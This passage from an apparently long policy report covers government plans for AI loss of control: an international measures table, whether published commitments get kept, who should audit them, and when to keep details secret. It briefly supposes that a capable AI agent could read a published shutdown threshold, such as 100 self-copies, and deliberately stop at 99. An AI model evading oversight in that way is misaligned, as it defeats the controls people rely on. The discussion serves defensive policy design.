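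If an agent from an American developer appeared in a Chinese network, officials there might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. Chen's article makes this danger plausible, since it treats American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. But an American official who receives such a call has to find out whose agent it is, and no federal law requires developers to disclose this.

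The United States and China would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. OhmyNews argues that the US government worries about AI escaping human control, while the Chinese government worries about it escaping the order of state and society, and counts American export controls among the risks. If the channel covered every risk on China's list, it would soon fill up with political complaints. A narrow rule would work better, such as requiring a call within an hour whenever an AI agent is active in the other country's networks and its operator cannot stop it.

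The table lists the main measures as of early December 2026. "None" means the document or law itself contains nothing on the point. "None reported" means published accounts contain nothing on it, though the full texts might. A dash marks an open question.

| | Anticipate | Prepare | Defend | Dates | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessments before public release; AI on the national list of dangers to monitor | Four-phase emergency system; guide for generative AI incidents | Guidance on circuit breakers and agents' permissions; mandatory agent standard in draft | None reported for loss of control | CAC guides the rules; companies carry the main responsibility |
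| European Union | Developers assess loss of control and forecast new capabilities | Reports within two days for critical infrastructure, five for cyber breaches | Commission can seek safeguards or a model's withdrawal | Enforcement since August 2026; older models by August 2027 | Commission for developers; member states for national security |
| Australia | Safety institute; reporting duty recommended | — | Stronger cybersecurity in public bodies recommended | None reported for the reporting duty | — |
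| Canada | Safety institute | Proposed ministerial power to stop a system lapsed when the bill died in January 2025 | Voluntary code for developers | Institute funded for five years from 2024 | Innovation ministry for the institute |
| Japan | Safety institute | Government can investigate and advise | No penalties in the 2025 Act | — | Headquarters led by the prime minister |
| South Korea | Safety institute; risk assessment for the largest models | Developers of those models must respond to safety incidents | Rules for ten high-impact fields; no national system for agents | Act in force since January 2026 | Science ministry |
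| Singapore | Research priorities | — | Voluntary guidance on deploying agents | Guidance updated in June 2026 | Infocomm Media Development Authority for the guidance |
| Bletchley and Seoul signatories | Shared research; thresholds planned | None | Support for a voluntary code of conduct | Thresholds due before the Paris summit of February 2025; missed | None |
| United States and China | Regular dialogue | Incident channel | None reported | Next exchange due by November 2026 | — |

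## Does publishing commitments make a government keep them?

The governments that promised at Seoul to set thresholds for dangerous AI models missed their deadline, and no minister faced any visible consequences. A published promise puts pressure on a government only if several other things happen too.

### How the pressure is supposed to work

Publishing a promise puts pressure on a government only if people can see the promise and tell whether it has been kept. Someone then has to check, and report any failure where people will notice. The failure also has to have consequences, such as a hostile hearing, a smaller budget or the loss of a minister's job. Officials who expect those consequences have a reason to finish the work on time.

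If each of these four links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a broken promise has consequences for the government about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the checking link holds only 10% of the time because hardly anyone checks, the figure falls to about 5%. Perfectly clear wording would then raise it only to about 6%, so it makes sense to strengthen the weakest link first.

Publishing commitments can also help a government keep them even when nobody would punish it for breaking them. A hospital manager who reads that manual fallbacks are due in 2029 can budget for them, and a civil servant can use a published date to argue for more staff.

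A vague promise can't be checked, because nobody can prove that a government has failed to "look at" something. Officials can meet an easy target, however clearly it is worded, without making anyone safer. Sometimes the body that checks progress is disbanded, as Britain's AI Council was less than two years into a ten-year strategy, or the government assesses itself. Progress reports may also leave out awkward promises, as Britain's did in 2022 with all three measures on long-term safety. Finally, a new government can cancel its predecessor's promise, in which case neither government has broken it.

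### What happened to the American orders

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has tracked the US government's promises on AI since the first Trump administration. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* summarises the institute's December 2022 study of two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers looked for evidence that the government had carried out each requirement. They also checked whether each of more than 200 federal agencies had identified its legal powers over AI and listed the ways it used AI.

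They found that implementation was weak and inconsistent, and often hard to verify. Publishing the requirements and giving them the force of law had not been enough to ensure that they were carried out consistently.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had 150 requirements, with clearer tasks, owners and deadlines than the earlier orders. After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. To check this claim, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as implemented only if its researchers found public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet. They counted a pilot programme to share computing power with researchers, because it had a website and its partners had announced it, but not a new working group at the Transportation Department, because they found no specific information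 about it elsewhere.

By this method, agencies had completed 11 of the 21 requirements and made progress on another eight. The researchers could not confirm the last two. The White House reported a success rate of 100%, but the researchers' count gives 90% if partial progress is included and 52% if it isn't. At 180 days, Stanford HAI could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 due requirements that the White House claimed were complete. Agencies may have completed some of the other 20 but described the work badly.

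GAO, Congress's auditor, could look at the agencies' own evidence. It reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it examined. But it had picked requirements with clear expectations and dates, so the result is little evidence that agencies implemented the vaguer ones.

Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) reported a White House official's claim that agencies had also met all the latest deadlines. Examples included competitions to build tools for veterans' health care, a report to the president on AI in criminal justice, and guidance for government contractors. An agency can complete such tasks by holding an event or issuing a document, but showing that an emergency team could stop an escaped AI agent is much harder.

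### What the revocation did

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than three months after that anniversary. Later that month he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write a new action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The budget office then issued two memoranda on speeding up the government's use and purchase of AI, according to GAO (2025).

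The most serious effect for loss of control was on the companies. The 2023 order had directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI* lists what the department would have collected, including plans to train powerful models, results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and plans to acquire large computing clusters. With this information, officials could have learned about a dangerous model before any customer saw it. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that the new administration cancelled the requirement to share safety test results.

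The revocation also ended much of the checking. Stanford HAI posted a notice that it would no longer update its tracker. Its *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), published on 17 January, called for more senior leadership, but the paper's advice on carrying out the order was out of date within a week.

Revoking an order harms continuing duties more than finished work. The government keeps the staff it has trained and the reports it has written, but developers stop sending in test results as soon as the duty ends. Most commitments on loss of control are continuing duties, such as reporting lines, drills and model tests. A law protects them better than an order because a president cannot repeal it alone, but the 2022 study found that agencies can neglect a law for years if nobody checks.

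### The British progress report

The British government counted 38 of the 50 actions in its AI Opportunities Action Plan as met. The count came from a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), so the department was assessing its own work. The data science team at 10 Downing Street built the accompanying dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, and neither office had much reason to judge progress strictly.

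However, the government's grading was at least partly candid. CMS found that the dashboard listed work to reform the law on text and data mining as not yet begun, which a government trying to hide its failures would probably have left out. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The overall score of 38 out of 50 (76%) did not show this weaker result.

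The score also depends on what counts as meeting an action. The UK government reports that it designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants companies to build data centres, but it lists getting them "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. It also reports that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans. This figure is more informative because it shows that hospitals are using the technology, but it does not show whether patients are healthier. Feng Li of Bayes Business School complains in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026) of a "predictable flurry of reassurance" around the anniversary.

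The table compares the British grades with the American ones.

| Promises | Who graded them | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order: 21 requirements due within 90 days | White House | The government's own account | 21 complete |
| The same 21 requirements | Stanford HAI | Public sources | 11 complete, 8 in progress, 2 unconfirmed |
| 2023 US order: 69 requirements due within 180 days and claimed as complete | Stanford HAI | Public sources | 49 confirmed |
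| 2023 US order: 13 requirements on management and staffing | GAO | Agencies' own evidence | 13 complete |
| 50 actions in the British plan, after one year | The department responsible | The government's own account | 38 met |
| 103 recommendations in the 2025 US Action Plan, after one year | Wilson Center | Public sources | 7 complete, 54 partly implemented, 9 in progress, 33 unverifiable |

The British and American rates in the last two rows differ tenfold, but they are not directly comparable because the plans have different aims and the Wilson Center used a stricter standard. The two British offices and the White House reported better results for themselves than outside reviewers generally found for governments, but GAO, which is independent, gave a perfect score. The results evidently depend on which promises are assessed and how much evidence the graders can see, as well as on who does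 the grading.

### Why these figures say little about cause

The figures don't show that publication made a government do anything it would not have done anyway. Agencies may have carried out Biden's order because the president wanted it done. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would have to know how often governments keep similar unpublished promises, and only people with access to confidential papers could find that out.

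Governments also choose what to publish. If officials published only the promises they expected to keep, and then kept 90% of those and 30% of the rest, published promises would look three times as reliable as secret ones even if publication had no effect.

The best evidence that outside checking works comes from the period between the two Stanford studies. After the first one, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and the next major order had clearer tasks and better reporting. Stanford HAI thinks the administration had learned from the criticism. This is plausible, but the researchers were judging the influence of their own work, and they acknowledge that media attention to AI had also grown. The change they observed was mainly in how well the government reported its progress. It is harder to tell whether the government kept more of its promises, because the earlier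 reporting was so poor.

A government could properly test whether publishing commitments makes agencies keep them by taking a large number of similar commitments, publishing a random half with their deadlines, and having an auditor track the rest in confidence. If agencies completed 70% of the published commitments and 50% of the others, the experiment would need roughly 90 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 2023 order, with its 150 requirements, was nearly big enough. A plan for loss of control with a dozen commitments is far too small, so ministers will have to decide without this kind of evidence whether to publish it.

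### Measuring whether the plan works

A government may keep every promise and still be no better protected. This is the main concern of *Measuring Up*, an Ada Lovelace Institute report described in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026). The institute found little evidence on whether measures to govern AI achieve their aims. Governments tend to count process indicators, such as whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment. The institute wants them to measure outcomes as well, including whether harm has fallen, and to rely less on organisations' self-assessments.

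AISI's staff numbers and its count of models tested, for example, are useful signs that it is busy and competent, but they do not show how often a test led a developer to fix a problem. A yearly count of dangerous behaviours found before release, and of those the developer then corrected, would be more useful than the number of models tested because it would be closer to measuring an outcome.

The institute's approach is hard to apply to loss of control because the outcome that matters most has never happened. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, a country has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a good plan halves the yearly chance, the country's chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years rises to about 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the plan had worked.

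Drills are the best substitute. A team that answers 19 of 20 unannounced calls is clearly better prepared than one that answers ten. Unlike a list of published documents, drills measure performance, and an auditor can repeat them. But their designers have to guess what a real escape would look like, so the government should also check its plan against real incidents, including minor ones, by recording how long it took to discover each agent and find out who operated it.

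The institute points out that deciding what to measure is a political choice. A finance ministry might want to count the hours that hospitals lose to fallback drills, while a patients' group might want to count how many hours a ward can run without AI. Both numbers matter, and an independent checker is more likely to publish both than either of them is.

### Who should do the checking

Auditors such as GAO and Britain's National Audit Office are best placed to establish the facts, because they can examine the agencies' own evidence and publish unwelcome findings without the agencies' permission. GAO found, for instance, that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, according to the Wilson Center. But most audits take months, and few auditors could judge whether a model is capable of escaping. They would need to borrow technical staff, who would have to come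 from outside the testing institute when the institute itself is being audited.

Parliamentary committees are better at making ministers face consequences for failure. A minister who has to explain a missed deadline in public has a strong reason not to miss the next one. However, committees have small staffs and many other subjects to cover, and the governing party's members may not want to embarrass their own ministers. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee could not get AISI to confirm a meeting for almost two months. A committee can do more if it starts with an auditor's findings. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on each of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. With such a report, a committee could ask agencies to explain their actions without first having to find out what they had done.

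An independent statutory body has a permanent duty to monitor one subject. Britain's Climate Change Committee, for example, reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress on climate policy. A similar body for AI could build up expertise, and ministers could not shut it down without changing the law. AISI could not do this job because it would have to assess its own work. But a new body would compete with AISI for the few people who understand frontier AI, so it seems hard to justify creating one to monitor a dozen commitments.

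Outside trackers are quick and cheap, and they need no permission to start. But they can cover only what the government makes public, and the government may make their work harder. Stanford HAI found that the American website AI.gov once collected information on AI policy from across the government, but by February 2024 was mainly recruiting AI specialists and gathering comments on draft rules. Trackers also depend on their funders' interest. Stanford's line-by-line tracker was last updated in June 2024, seven months before the order it tracked ended.

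| Checker | What it can see | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Agencies' own records, and secret ones with clearance | Reliable facts | Slow, with little expertise in AI |
| Parliamentary committee | What ministers and witnesses tell it | Makes ministers answer in public | Few staff and divided loyalties |
| Statutory body | Whatever its founding law allows | Lasting expertise | Expensive, and has to compete for scarce staff |
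| Outside tracker | Public sources | Fast and independent | Cannot check secret work, and may stop at any time |

A sensible arrangement for a small plan would be a yearly audit, followed by a committee hearing within a month or two. The officials responsible would publish their drill results every quarter, because AI changes a lot in a year. David Robinson, until recently a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". Outside trackers could draw attention to problems between audits.

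The White House's accord with AI companies has a weaker arrangement. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the administration set some dates for it in early December 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

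With these dates, a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the company picks and pays the auditor, and the auditor's name would not show whether the company had passed the audit. Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law". The government could strengthen it somewhat by publishing a list of the companies that met each date.

### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of their plans secret, such as lists of vulnerable sites and the questions used to test models. Even the fact that an agency missed a deadline can be sensitive. Stanford HAI accepts that the US government might reasonably refuse to say which agencies had not assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, since this would reveal which were unprepared.

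A further reason, specific to loss of control, is that the AI system may read the plan. If a government announced that it would cut off a data centre once an agent had made 100 copies of itself, a capable agent could stop at 99. Current models probably could not exploit such a rule for long, but a published threshold may end up in the training data of models that could.

Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it serves. In August 2026, Tucker reported that the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret. The White House's voluntary testing framework was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies had to publish test results or say who had taken part.

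The secrecy covered harmless facts as well as dangerous ones. Taking part in the reviews is apparently not very sensitive, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, openly said that his company had submitted its Astra model. Yet the public would have had no way of knowing if the other developers had stayed out. Similarly, CAISI said in May that it had carried out about 40 evaluations, but US officials did not name the models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (2026). Without the names, the public can't tell whether the tests covered every leading developer, which would be a serious programme, or only two companies, which would leave large gaps.

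A government can avoid most of the conflict between publishing a commitment and protecting secrets by deciding separately which parts to publish. It can usually publish who is responsible, what they will do and by when, because these details are rarely secret, and withhold the methods, locations and detailed results, which often are secret.

### How to check a secret plan

A government can publish its strategy and put the sensitive details in a classified annex. For example, it might publicly promise that by the end of 2029 every large hospital will be able to run for three days without AI, and list the hospitals and their weaknesses in the annex. Ministers could also use the annex to hide embarrassing promises. To discourage this, the public version should include the number of commitments in the annex, and an auditor with security clearance should confirm that number and report how many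 the government has kept.

A committee whose members may see secret material can then question ministers about the annex. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already does this for the intelligence agencies, and its published reports mark where it has removed sensitive passages. Parliament would have to make sure the committee's remit also covered AISI's secret work. Cleared committees can apply pressure in private, but voters have to trust their account of what they find. The committees may also come to share the outlook of the agencies they oversee, so they work best alongside an auditor who gathers facts independently.

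Delayed release suits information that is dangerous only for a time. If an exercise shows that nobody can shut down a particular data centre, the government can fix the problem and publish the finding afterwards. It can also hold back a test result until the developer has corrected the model. The delay should end automatically, perhaps after six months, unless a named official extends it and tells the cleared committee why. Otherwise a temporary secret can easily become permanent. Some findings, such as a method for getting round the safeguards of every current model, will stay dangerous for longer, and the committee could agree to keep those in the annex.

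The division might look like this for the three tasks of anticipating, preparing and defending:

| Task | Public at once | Public after a delay | Secret, but open to cleared auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Which developers give access, how many models the institute tests, and how long it has for each | Test results for each model, and what the developer fixed | Test questions and the exact thresholds for an alert |
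| Prepare | Who is in charge, what they may order, and the date and overall result of each exercise | What went wrong in the exercise, once officials have fixed it | Emergency contact numbers and the methods for tracing an agent |
| Defend | The standards that hospitals and power companies have to meet, and the share that meet them | Common faults that inspectors found | The names of weak sites, and maps of their networks |

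Totals can reveal more than officials intend. If a country has only two power companies and the government reports that half failed an inspection, an attacker has only two companies to check. In that case, the government should give the result to the cleared auditor and publish a combined figure for several industries.

Under these rules, the White House could have kept its test questions secret in August 2026 and still published the conditions for taking part, the names of the companies that had joined, and how many days of access each one gave. This information would have been of little help to an attacker, and Congress could have used it to identify the developers that had stayed out and ask them why.
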